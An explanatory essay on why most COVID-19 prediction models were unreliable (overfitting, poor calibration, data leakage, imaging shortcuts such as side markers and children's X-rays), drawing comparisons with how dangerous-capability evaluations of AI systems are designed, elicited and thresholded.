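# The failure of COVID-19 prediction models and its lessons for rushed AI safety evaluation

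## What is a prediction model, and what is a dangerous-capability evaluation?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a person's data to estimate the chance of having a disease or of a later outcome such as death. In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published hundreds of them, hoping to help doctors decide whom to admit and whom to watch most closely. Most had good reported scores. In *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a review first published in 2020 and updated until 2022, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues found a median score of 0.81 among models for patients with the disease, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But they rated 545 of the 606 model developments and tests they examined at high risk of bias, meaning the models would probably do worse in practice. They advised against routine use of most of the models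 until someone had tested them on other patients.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as aiding a biological or cyber attack. Companies that build advanced AI systems now rely on these evaluations, and the results can determine whether a company releases a system. Rushed evaluations may go wrong as the COVID-19 models did, though how far the comparison holds is open to dispute.

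### What a prediction model gives out, and how to score it

A diagnostic model estimates the chance that a patient has a disease now, while a prognostic model estimates the chance of a future event, such as death within 30 days. For example, a hypothetical 74-year-old woman arrives at hospital with an oxygen saturation of 89% and a high level of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. A simple prognostic model multiplies her age, oxygen saturation and C-reactive protein level each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If her sum is −0.85, her predicted risk of dying within 30 days is 30%.

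Real models can be almost this simple. *Validation of a simple risk stratification tool for COVID-19 mortality* (Horvath, Lind and colleagues, 2022) tested a score that gives one point per decade of age, four for an oxygen saturation below 92%, eight for raised C-reactive protein and four for raised creatinine, a marker of kidney function. The score predicts death in hospital, with no fixed time limit. More than half of the diagnostic models that Wynants and colleagues found used medical images instead.

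Two properties of a model's prediction matter, and a model can have one without the other, as five more invented patients show. When each patient arrived, models A and B both estimated the patient's risk of dying within 30 days.

| Patient | Risk, model A | Risk, model B | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | 0.5% | alive |
| Ben | 15% | 1.5% | alive |
| Carla | 30% | 3% | alive |
| David | 65% | 6.5% | dead |
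| Eva | 85% | 8.5% | dead |
| Deaths expected | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2 observed |

The C index is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it. Two patients died and three lived, which makes six pairs of one dead and one living patient. In all six, both models gave the higher risk to the patient who died, so both have a C index of 1. If model A had given Carla 65% and David 30%, it would have ranked one of the six pairs wrongly and its C index would have been 0.83, which is also the median that Wynants and colleagues report for COVID-19 mortality models. For yes-or-no outcomes, the C index equals the AUC, the name many papers use.

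Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies: of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should have the outcome. Adding up the risks in each column gives the number of deaths the model leads one to expect. Model A's total fits what happened and model B's is ten times too low. A hospital that admits everyone with a risk above 10% would, on model B, send all five home. The C index cannot reveal this, because it depends only on the order of the risks. (Five patients are far too few to judge calibration in earnest. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without.)

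The same paper gives an example from heart disease where this mattered. In two million British patients, two models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease had nearly identical AUCs, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham score. But Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

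### From development to clinical use

Development means fitting a model's weights to the records of past patients whose outcomes are already known. Scoring the model on those same patients overstates its performance because of overfitting, in which the model fits the accidents of a small dataset and then performs worse on new data. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates how large the effect can be. The study repeatedly built models on samples of different sizes from the records of 20,207 trauma patients, giving each model four real predictors of death and ten that were pure noise. A model built on all the records had a C index of 0.815. Models built on small samples and scored on the same patients had C indexes ranging from 0.7 to just under 1. Overfitting also worsens calibration by making high predicted risks too high and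 low ones too low.

The first check on a model is internal validation, which tests it on data from the same source as its development data. Researchers often set aside a random part of their patients for this test. Collins and colleagues generally advise against this because it leaves too few patients in a small dataset to develop or test the model well, and it tempts researchers to split the data again until they get a result they like. They prefer cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, or bootstrapping. Bootstrapping repeats the whole model-building procedure on hundreds of random resamples of the data, measures how much worse each resulting model performs on the original data than on its own resample, and subtracts the average drop from the original model's score on its development data.

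Neither method protects against data leakage, in which a model in development receives information it would not have in real use, making its test score too high. Having records of one patient on both sides of a split is enough to cause it. Internal validation also won't expose a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but has no real connection with the thing to be detected. Suppose one hospital supplied all the scans of sick patients and another supplied all the scans of healthy ones. Any mark that only the first hospital's scanner leaves would then separate the two groups in both the development half and the test half.

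External validation tests a model on data from a different source, place or period, and is harder to pass by accident. In *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*, Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020) built their 4C Mortality Score on 35,463 patients in British hospitals, using eight variables that doctors have at admission, and tested it on 22,361 patients who entered the study later. The AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.77, and calibration was excellent. This was a mild test because the later patients came from the same hospital network, and Wynants and colleagues count a split by time within one study as internal validation.

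*Clinical Utility of 4C Mortality Scores among Japanese COVID-19 Patients* (Ocho, Hagiya et al., 2022) applied the score to 206 patients in two Japanese hospitals and found that it ranked them well by risk of death, with an AUC of 0.84. But only 13.3% of the patients it labeled high-risk died, compared with 31.4% in the British data. The Japanese figures are rough because there were only 21 deaths, and treatment had changed since the British data were collected. Still, a doctor in Okayama who quoted the British percentages would probably have frightened patients unnecessarily.

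A model that passes a validation test may still need recalibrating to local patients. Finding out whether doctors make better decisions with it than without it takes a separate study, such as a randomised trial. Collins and colleagues dislike the word "validated". Patients and treatments change, so a good result in one hospital in one year does not guarantee good results elsewhere or later.

Reviewers judge how much to believe a published score by assessing its risk of bias, that is, whether the study's design or analysis probably distorts the reported performance. Their standard tool has been PROBAST, introduced in 2019, with 20 questions about the participants, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. In *PROBAST+AI*, Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a version that also covers machine learning, and they point out that the distortion can make a model look better or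 worse than it is. A paper can therefore report a high C index and still have a high risk of bias. The rating concerns the evidence for the model, so a badly tested model might still be a good one.

### From a threat to a release decision

The AI systems relevant here are general-purpose models, chiefly language models, which are trained on vast quantities of text and can answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks. Training can give them abilities that their developers neither intended nor foresaw. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out an early plan for finding the dangerous ones. It lists nine, including cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition, and is concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Under this plan, dangerous-capability evaluations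 test what a system is able to do, while alignment evaluations test what it is inclined to do.

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with choosing a threat. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if staff can identify a causal pathway from the AI system to severe harm, and that they write a threat model for each category. Outside experts supply information, but an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and no third party validates them.

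Evaluators then need something they can measure. They cannot let a system help with a real attack to see if the attack succeeds, so they use a safer task as a proxy. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, note that everything after this step depends on the assumption that the proxy is a good one. The degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures is called construct validity. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an example of choosing proxies. Meta's evaluators started with two catastrophic outcomes defined in company policy, focusing on biological agents, and settled on public and private sets of questions about biological knowledge and laboratory work, including the Virology Capabilities Test.

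Next, evaluators try the system on the task. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort they put into drawing out the system's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Barnett and Thiergart report that in one security test, the language model GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws in a certain class. When other researchers gave the same model better software and tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A success proves that the system has the ability, but a failure can mean either that the system lacks it or that the evaluators did not find it. In the second case, the test wrongly indicates that a danger is absent. Evaluators usually test a checkpoint, a saved version of the model at one point in its training. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests at regular intervals during training as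 well as before release.

Last, the developer compares the result with a threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two. A system with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a High system. For a Critical system, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the system. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and gave this as one reason for strengthening monitoring and containment throughout training.

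Other developers set their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind (2025) reserves its most rigorous measures for what it calls Critical Capability Levels and uses early-warning evaluations in assessing them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote that policy in February 2026, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for Risk Reports and their external review. Meta's evaluators compared their model with similar models that anyone could already download and found that it did no better on the biology tests. That comparison is informative about added risk, provided the earlier models were safe enough.

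### Kinds of test, and who runs them

Question sets are the cheapest kind of evaluation. The system answers the questions, and a computer or an expert marks the answers. Their particular weakness is contamination, the name for leakage in tests of language models. A test is contaminated if the questions or answers were in the training data, or if the system can find them during the test.

In agent tasks, the AI system uses a set of tools to pursue a goal, and evaluators check whether it succeeds. Cybench, a common example, consists of 40 professional-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player must break into a prepared computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

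An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. It is the type of evaluation that most directly tests the worry about misuse, which is that AI might help someone succeed who would otherwise fail. The amount of help can vary a good deal between parts of a task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which set its thresholds before measuring, found no scientific uplift in the chemical domain, but the model's help in improving the operational side of existing plans came close to the threshold.

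Developers run most of these tests on their own systems, and Shevlane and colleagues thought there was no substitute for that, since developers know their models best and have the fullest access to them. Government bodies also run tests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran Cybench and a second set of tasks on two open models, varying settings such as the randomness of the output to see how much they affected the results. Independent organisations run the rest, with as much access as the developer allows. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" at the company. AI safety researchers objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that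 the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised.

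## What did reviewers find when they checked the COVID models?

The conclusion that nearly all COVID-19 models were unfit for use is based mainly on two systematic reviews, in which researchers search the literature by a fixed procedure and assess every study that meets their criteria. Wynants and colleagues reviewed prediction models of every kind, while a team led from Cambridge reviewed only machine-learning models for chest X-rays and CT scans.

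### The review of all prediction models

Wynants and colleagues published the first version of their review in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, on 7 April 2020, less than four weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. They call it a living review because they kept repeating the search and revising the results. The third update, based on a search that ended on 1 July 2020, included 232 models or validations, 87 of them new, from 169 studies. For the final version, they extended the search to 17 February 2021, screened 126,978 titles in all, and included 731 models or validations from 412 studies.

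At least two reviewers independently assessed each study. They recorded its methods on a standard form, then rated its risk of bias with PROBAST. A study is rated at low risk of bias overall only if it is rated low on all four parts of the tool. The reviewers worked from the papers and did not run the models. They took each C index from the strongest test the paper reported, but for 16% of the entries in the final version, the paper reported no internal or external validation.

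The team rated 226 of the 232 entries in the third update at high risk of bias, six at unclear risk and none at low risk. For the final version, they set diagnostic models aside because laboratory tests had become easy to get. They concentrated on 606 entries, nearly all about the prognosis of patients who already had the disease, and rated 545 (90%) at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk.

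An entry could have several faults. The most common was too small a sample, in 67% of entries. In 56%, the researchers evaluated the model's performance incompletely or with unsuitable statistics, often by leaving out calibration. In 48%, they mishandled missing data, for example by dropping every patient with an incomplete record, and in 41%, they did not properly account for overfitting.

All of these are faults of analysis. The analysis had a high risk of bias in 87% of entries, compared with 18% for the participants, 17% for the outcome and 4% for the predictors. In a quarter of the entries, the analysis was the only part not rated at low risk of bias. Wynants and colleagues conclude that a better statistical analysis would have avoided the problem in these cases. That is a little generous, because under PROBAST a small sample is a fault of analysis, and no statistical method can add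 patients to a dataset.

### The review of chest-imaging models

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020. They kept 415 after screening titles and abstracts, and 319 after reading the full texts. Then, before assessing any model for bias, they removed every paper that did not describe its method well enough for someone else to reproduce it, a step the *BMJ* team did not have. This left 61 papers (62 in the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021).

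Most of the 319 papers used deep learning, in which a neural network learns which features of an image matter. These papers had to satisfy eight items from a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging, and 215 of 254 failed. Over half of those 215 missed three or more items. Among the 215, 61% did not properly explain how the researchers chose their final model, 58% did not explain how they prepared the images, and 49% gave too little detail about training. Papers using older methods, in which researchers define the features themselves, had to name their data and score at least 6 out of 36 on a different scale. Of 68 such papers, 44 fell short.

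The 61 remaining papers were the best documented in the literature, but they did badly too. Only 13 reported an external validation, and in one of those the researchers had unknowingly tested their model on images they had also used to train it. Thirteen papers made their code available, seven of them with the trained model's parameters. On PROBAST, 54 papers had a high risk of bias in at least one part, and the other seven had an unclear risk in at least one. Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use, because no paper had a reproducible description, good machine-learning practice and enough external validation to justify wider use.

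| Review | Studies up to | What the team rated | High risk | Unclear | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wynants and colleagues, third update | 1 July 2020 | 232 models or validations | 226 | 6 | 0 |
| Roberts and colleagues, preprint | 3 October 2020 | 61 papers | 54 | 7 | 0 |
| Wynants and colleagues, final version | 17 February 2021 | 606 models or validations | 545 | 32 | 29 |

The main weakness of the imaging models was the choice of participants, which created a high risk of bias in 45 of the 61 imaging papers. Often the researchers had taken scans from public collections that anyone could contribute to, or had compared adults who had COVID-19 with small children who did not. The researchers behind the prognostic models had mostly studied suitable patients, but too few of them, and had analysed the data poorly.

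### What the verdicts mean

A high risk of bias is a reason to distrust a model's reported score, but it doesn't establish how good the model is. For example, the study that developed the Xie model, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of dying, was not rated at low risk of bias. A later study that was rated at low risk tested 22 existing models and scores on 411 patients at a single British centre. The Xie model was one of the two best at predicting death, and its predicted risks were only slightly inaccurate.

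A low risk-of-bias rating means that readers can trust the reported result, even if it shows that the model performs poorly. In that same British study, C indexes ranged from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.78. The study accounts for all 22 validations that Wynants and colleagues rated low risk. Seven of the 381 new models were also rated low risk.

A model can be rated "unclear" because its paper leaves out a detail. In the third update, Wynants and colleagues rated the 4C Mortality Score "unclear", despite its large dataset, because the paper did not clearly answer one of the PROBAST questions about the analysis. They still named it one of two promising models.

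The reviewers counted each model once for every study in which it appeared, so "731 failed models" is inaccurate, although there were hundreds of different models. Of the 606 entries in the final analysis, 381 were new models and 225 were external validations of existing ones, including scores that doctors had used before the pandemic, such as the early-warning score NEWS2.

The University of Cambridge overstated the imaging review's findings when the final version was published. It announced that none of more than 300 models in the 2020 literature was suitable for detecting or diagnosing COVID-19 from standard medical images, but Roberts and colleagues had assessed only 62 papers for bias. They had excluded more than 250 others for poor documentation, which they state was not a judgement on the models' quality. Some of the excluded papers had appeared in leading journals, and several were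 preprints that might have passed after revision. It is therefore fairer to call the excluded models unproven than unusable.

The two reviews showed that hospitals had almost no sound evidence for choosing one model over another, or for using any of them. MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021) went further, with a headline that ended "None of them helped." The reviews could not establish that, because neither team measured what happened to patients when doctors used a model.

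The two reviews reached similar conclusions, but they are not fully independent checks. Both teams used PROBAST, and at least three members of the *BMJ* team had helped to write it. Some of the cut-offs are also conventions. Roberts and colleagues gave a poor mark for sample size to any model trained on fewer than 500 COVID-19 images, though they conceded that it is hard to tell in advance whether a deep-learning model will overfit. A more lenient cut-off would have improved some marks, but it would hardly have made a study reliable if it lacked external validation and used toddlers as its comparison group.

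### Did hospitals use the models?

About 160 of the 381 new prognostic models came in a form doctors could use, such as a points score, a chart for reading off the risk or, in 35 cases, a web calculator. For 262 of the 381, the researchers did not publish the underlying equation. Wynants and colleagues also found hospitals using models that had no scientific publication, which their review could not cover.

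There is no good count of how many doctors relied on such tools. Center for Health Journalism's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* describes a survey of 80 hospitals by the news site MedCity News. Of the 26 that replied, 12 had used machine learning or automated decision systems in their response to the pandemic. Because two thirds of the hospitals did not reply, the true share could be much higher or lower. Several hospitals had built their own models, such as ones to predict who would test positive when testing supplies ran short.

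The best-known case among the imaging models is COVID-Net, a neural network for finding COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Researchers at the University of Washington's Allen School found that it and similar models relied on shortcuts. There is evidence that multiple hospitals deployed COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it to treat patients or only for research. Alex DeGrave, one of the researchers, thought it safe to assume that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test and hospitals feared liability. DeGrave acknowledged, however, that complete information on deployment did not exist.

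The clearest case of wide use is the Epic Deterioration Index, a model that predates the pandemic and combines a hospital patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a single risk score. Epic sells the electronic record systems that many American hospitals run on, so the index was already available to them when COVID-19 arrived. Epic reported that 21 organisations were using it for more than 16,000 patients with the disease. According to a summary in KFF Health News' *‘Err On The Side Of Patient Care’*, the news outlet STAT found in April 2020 that dozens of hospitals were using the index while many were still struggling to check whether it worked on COVID-19. Ordinarily, they would have tried it on hundreds of patients first.

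*Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021) then tested the index independently on 392 COVID-19 admissions at a large academic hospital, calculating it every 15 minutes. In 103 of these admissions, the patient later needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The AUC was 0.79. At a high-risk threshold that the researchers considered clinically relevant, the index flagged 14% of the patients, and about three quarters of those deteriorated, typically a day after the first warning. But it flagged only 39% of the patients who deteriorated, missing roughly 60 of the 103.

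Later tests found similar results on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies of the index, covering patients with and without COVID-19, and found an AUC of 0.79. The company's own figures, pooled the same way, gave 0.80. On average, then, hospitals that adopted the index without testing it got roughly the performance its maker had reported. But results varied widely by site. Among patients with COVID-19, the AUC was 0.80 and 0.79 in two studies from the University of Michigan, but 0.63 in a third elsewhere. A hospital could not have known in advance which result to expect, and Patel and colleagues urge every hospital to test the tools on its own patients before using them.

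Web calculators could reach doctors even faster, because nobody had to install anything. Wynants and colleagues cite the website of Surgisphere, an American data company, as an example of calculators that went online while the paper was still under review. The African Federation for Emergency Medicine had worked with Surgisphere on a severity score for clinics with few resources, and promoted it from April 2020. In *Surgisphere Fallout Hits African Nonprofit’s COVID-19 Efforts*, Offord describes the score as an aid to deciding which patients should get scarce medical equipment.

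In early June, *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted papers that used Surgisphere's data, after the company failed to give co-authors or an outside auditor access to the raw records. Retraction Watch's *Group withdraws COVID-19 scoring tool based on Surgisphere data* (2020) reprints the 5 June response in which the federation told clinicians to stop using the score at once. Within days, the company's four web tools were offline. This failing was worse than most of those in the two reviews because nobody outside the company could check the data behind the score, whereas readers of a badly analysed study can at least see how many patients it had.

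### Did the models harm patients?

There is very little direct evidence that the models harmed patients. The federation wrote that it was embarrassed to have promoted the score, but it did not report harm to any patient. The Michigan study counted the deteriorating patients whom the Epic index failed to flag, but nurses and doctors were also watching those patients, so the count does not show that the missed flags delayed anyone's treatment. Wynants and colleagues warn only that inaccurate models could do more harm than good.

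A model that underestimated a patient's risk could have led a crowded hospital to send the patient home. To show that this happened, researchers would need to know which scores doctors saw and what they would have done without them. Without such records, the lack of known victims is weak evidence that the models were safe. For the imaging models, the best available explanation is probably DeGrave's, that they did little damage because few doctors depended on them.

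## How could a model score highly without detecting the disease?

Roberts and colleagues assessed chest X-ray models, and those built on the two most successful network designs had reported accuracies of 88% to 99%. A model can score this highly without detecting the disease. The test images may have been in its training data, or it may use information that a doctor would not yet have when the prediction is needed. It may also tell sick people from healthy people by differences between their scans that exist only because the scans came from different places.

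### A classification of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, group such errors into eight types. They define leakage as a spurious relationship between the predictors and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data.

| Group | Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not separate | No test set | Researchers score the model on its own training data |
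| | Joint preparation | They fill in missing values using all the data, including the test set |
| | Joint selection | They pick the predictors that work best in all the data, and only then split it |
| | Duplicates | The same record is in both parts |
| Illegitimate predictors | Stand-in for the outcome | Blood-pressure drugs serve as a predictor of high blood pressure |
| Test data unlike the cases the claim is about | Temporal leakage | The test data for a forecasting model predate its training data |
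| | Dependence | Different images of one patient are in both parts |
| | Sampling bias | Researchers leave the borderline cases out of the test |

Earlier work had not counted sampling bias as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because, like other leakage, it creates a false link between predictors and outcome and inflates the score. Their definition therefore covers many shortcuts. Their examples include pneumonia models that failed on X-rays from a new hospital because it produced its images slightly differently from the original hospital.

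The 2023 paper collected 22 reviews in which researchers had documented errors in their own fields. All 22 reported leakage, in a total of 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews, covering 648 papers across 30 fields. The list includes 16 of the 62 imaging papers in the final version of Roberts and colleagues' review, and 156 of the 171 papers in a review of legal research.

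These totals are not an error rate, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that reported failures. The totals therefore omit fields where nobody looked for leakage, or where somebody looked and found none. But most of the reviewers read only the papers, so they must have missed errors that were visible only in the code. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that the total is a vast underestimate, since systematic searches in many fields have found leakage in most of the studies sampled.

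Kapoor and Narayanan also examined the code for civil war prediction themselves. Several papers in leading political science journals had claimed that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. All of these papers had leakage. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression.

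### Test images that the model has already seen

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 images in a test set are copies of training images. The model has memorised the copies and classifies all 300 correctly. It also classifies 70% of the other 700 correctly, which adds 490 correct answers. Its reported accuracy is 790 out of 1,000, or 79%, although its accuracy on new patients is only 70%.

The inflation depends on the share of copies in the test set. Copies would have to make up 83% of the test set to raise the same model's score from 70% to 95%, and 97% to raise it to 99%. Duplicates alone therefore probably don't explain the highest X-ray scores, unless almost the whole test set overlapped with the training data.

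Near-copies can also have this effect. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, and most of the deep-learning papers on CT that Roberts and colleagues reviewed used single slices or even smaller patches. If researchers shuffle all the slices before splitting them into training and test sets, most patients will have slices in both, and neighbouring slices of one lung look nearly the same. Researchers may also duplicate images of the disease when they have few of them, to balance the classes. If they do this before splitting the data, some of the same images will end up in both sets.

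Public image collections made the problem harder to notice. The same scan could easily be in several of them, and some people merged collections and released the result under a new name. Roberts and colleagues call these merged collections "Frankenstein" datasets, and describe one whose maker had combined several collections without realising that one already contained another. A researcher who trains a model on one collection and tests it on a second may believe the two are independent when they share many images.

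Gueguim Kana and colleagues built a web-based tool for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They trained their model on two public collections, one of COVID-19 cases and one of pneumonia cases. For what they described as external validation, they used the COVID-19 Radiography Database, which already included both collections. Nothing in the test would have revealed the mistake, because a model that has memorised its test images appears to perform well on them. The only way to find it was to trace where the images came from, and Roberts and colleagues found that many papers gave little attention to this.

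They also warn of a slower form of overfitting that no single team can prevent. If hundreds of teams compete for the best score on one public dataset, the winning design will partly fit chance patterns in that dataset, even if every team splits its data correctly.

### Predictors from the wrong moment

Kapoor and Narayanan give an example from a real study, in which a model used patients' blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. Patients who take these drugs have normally been diagnosed already, so the model's prediction only repeats a doctor's diagnosis. The model would not have this information for a patient who has not yet seen a doctor.

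In prognosis, the usual risk is that a valid predictor is measured too late. When a COVID-19 patient arrives at hospital, the doctor has one set of blood results. A researcher who looks at the records months later has every result up to the day the patient went home or died. Blood taken shortly before death will often show that the patient is dying, so a model that uses it will score very well at predicting death when the prediction is no longer useful.

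*Time-to-Death Longitudinal Characterization of Clinical Variables and Longitudinal Prediction of Mortality* shows how much a model's performance can depend on when its data were collected. Its model had an AUC between 0.80 and 0.99 in the last four days before death and above 0.70 five to ten days before. Predictions from admission data were relatively poor. Timing made less difference in *Predictive Models of Mortality for Hospitalized Patients With COVID-19*, which covered 375 patients at Tongji Hospital in Wuhan, of whom 174 died. Models using blood tests from the whole stay were generally more accurate than models limited to the first 12 hours, but the limited ones still reached accuracies as high as 94%.

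Both studies disclosed the difference, and a hospital could reasonably recalculate a patient's risk every day. But it would be wrong to quote the late figure as if it described a decision at admission. Counting backwards from death is also hard to apply in practice, because no doctor knows that a patient is four days from dying. A more realistic test would take every patient on, say, the third day in hospital and check how well the model predicted who later died.

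In some imaging studies, information also passed between predictor and outcome. In four of the 61 papers that Roberts and colleagues assessed, whoever measured the predictors already knew the outcome. Other researchers decided which patients had the disease by looking at the same images that the model then had to classify. A high score against those labels shows that the model can imitate the person who assigned them, who may have been wrong about the infection.

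### When sick and healthy scans come from different places

Suppose hospital A supplies 500 chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19, hospital B supplies 500 from people without it, and each hospital prints its own label in the corner. A model that uses only the label will classify every image correctly, including those held out for testing. At hospital C, all the X-rays have the same label, so the model makes the same prediction for everyone. If half the patients there are infected, its accuracy is 50% and its AUC is 0.5.

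Many of the early COVID-19 studies had almost exactly this design. Their positive images came from a public collection that Cohen and colleagues had compiled from publications and websites, and their negative images came from older collections. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) tested in April 2020 how well a network could do on such data with most of the lungs hidden. They took Cohen's collection, which then held 144 frontal X-rays, and three collections without COVID-19. They painted a black square over the centre of every image and trained a network to identify which collection the image came from using what was left.

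For every pair of collections, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.999. By comparison, a well-known model for telling pneumonia from healthy lungs, with the lungs in full view, had an AUC of 0.76. With the largest square, the network correctly identified only 88 of the 144 images from Cohen's collection, but it rarely mistook an image from the other three for one of Cohen's, which was enough for a high AUC. A model trained to detect COVID-19 on such data could therefore have scored very well by learning what the older collections looked like.

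Maguolo and Nanni then trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, still with the lungs hidden, and took the negative test images from a collection left out of training. The AUC was 0.68 with one collection left out, 0.62 with another and 0.36 with the third, which is worse than guessing. The third collection contained children's X-rays, which look very different from the adult images. The network had probably learned to recognise the two familiar collections as free of COVID-19, and so grouped the unfamiliar children's X-rays with the COVID-19 images.

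Those children's X-rays were also a popular comparison group, used in 16 of the 61 papers in Roberts and colleagues' review, commonly without mention of the patients' ages. Kermany and colleagues had collected them before the pandemic from patients aged one to five, while COVID-19 X-rays came almost entirely from adults. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that the children's rib cages are visibly different in size and that neural networks can learn this difference. In one of the earliest studies, Narin and colleagues compared 50 of Cohen's COVID-19 images with 50 healthy ones from the children's collection and reported 98% accuracy. Body size alone might have been enough to reach that accuracy. A model that had learned only to tell adults from small children would label every patient on an adult ward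 as infected. According to Maguolo and Nanni, the healthy images in the original COVID-Net data were also children's, so that network may have learned age as well.

The problem remains even when the datasets exclude children and the images show the lungs. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built two datasets to find out what networks use when given the whole image. Dataset I followed the design of the published studies. Dataset II was meant to be fairer, with COVID-positive and COVID-negative images from one Spanish region and a shared research team.

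| | COVID-19 X-rays | X-rays without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408, from publications and websites | 112,120, from one American hospital |
| Dataset II | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

The researchers trained a network of a type common in the COVID-19 literature on Dataset I. It did very well on new images from the same dataset, but lost half of its predictive performance on Dataset II. A network trained on Dataset II also performed well on its own held-out images and poorly on Dataset I, although the researchers had expected this reverse experiment to go better. The Spanish images came from different hospitals and years, and those differences were apparently enough to cause the same failure.

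A model's score can drop on outside data for other reasons, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several. They tested simpler models, which might have been less prone to picking up irrelevant details, and found the same gap. They also checked whether the gap arose because the two datasets defined the disease differently. Many of the published images showed obvious lung damage, while the Spanish hospitals had labelled patients by laboratory test, whether or not their lungs looked abnormal. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

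The researchers then looked for the features behind the predictions. Maps of the most influential parts of each image sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the edges of the picture, the diaphragm, or the side marker, a small letter that shows which side of the patient is which. The style of the marker differed between the collections. To test whether this mattered, they swapped the markers on one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had such a large effect. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These results come from single images chosen to illustrate the effect, so they do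 not measure how much the markers contributed on average.

Some shortcuts also work on outside data, so an external test may not expose them. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or from back to front, in images from new hospitals as well as familiar ones. Staff often use the front-to-back view for patients who are too ill to stand, so the view can be a clue to severe illness almost anywhere. A model that relied on it might pass an external test while telling doctors only that the patient was too ill to get out of bed, which they would already know. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for a minority of their model's performance, because half the performance disappeared on outside data and some of the rest probably came from shortcuts that survived. This conclusion is a judgement, since they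 did not measure how much the surviving shortcuts contributed.

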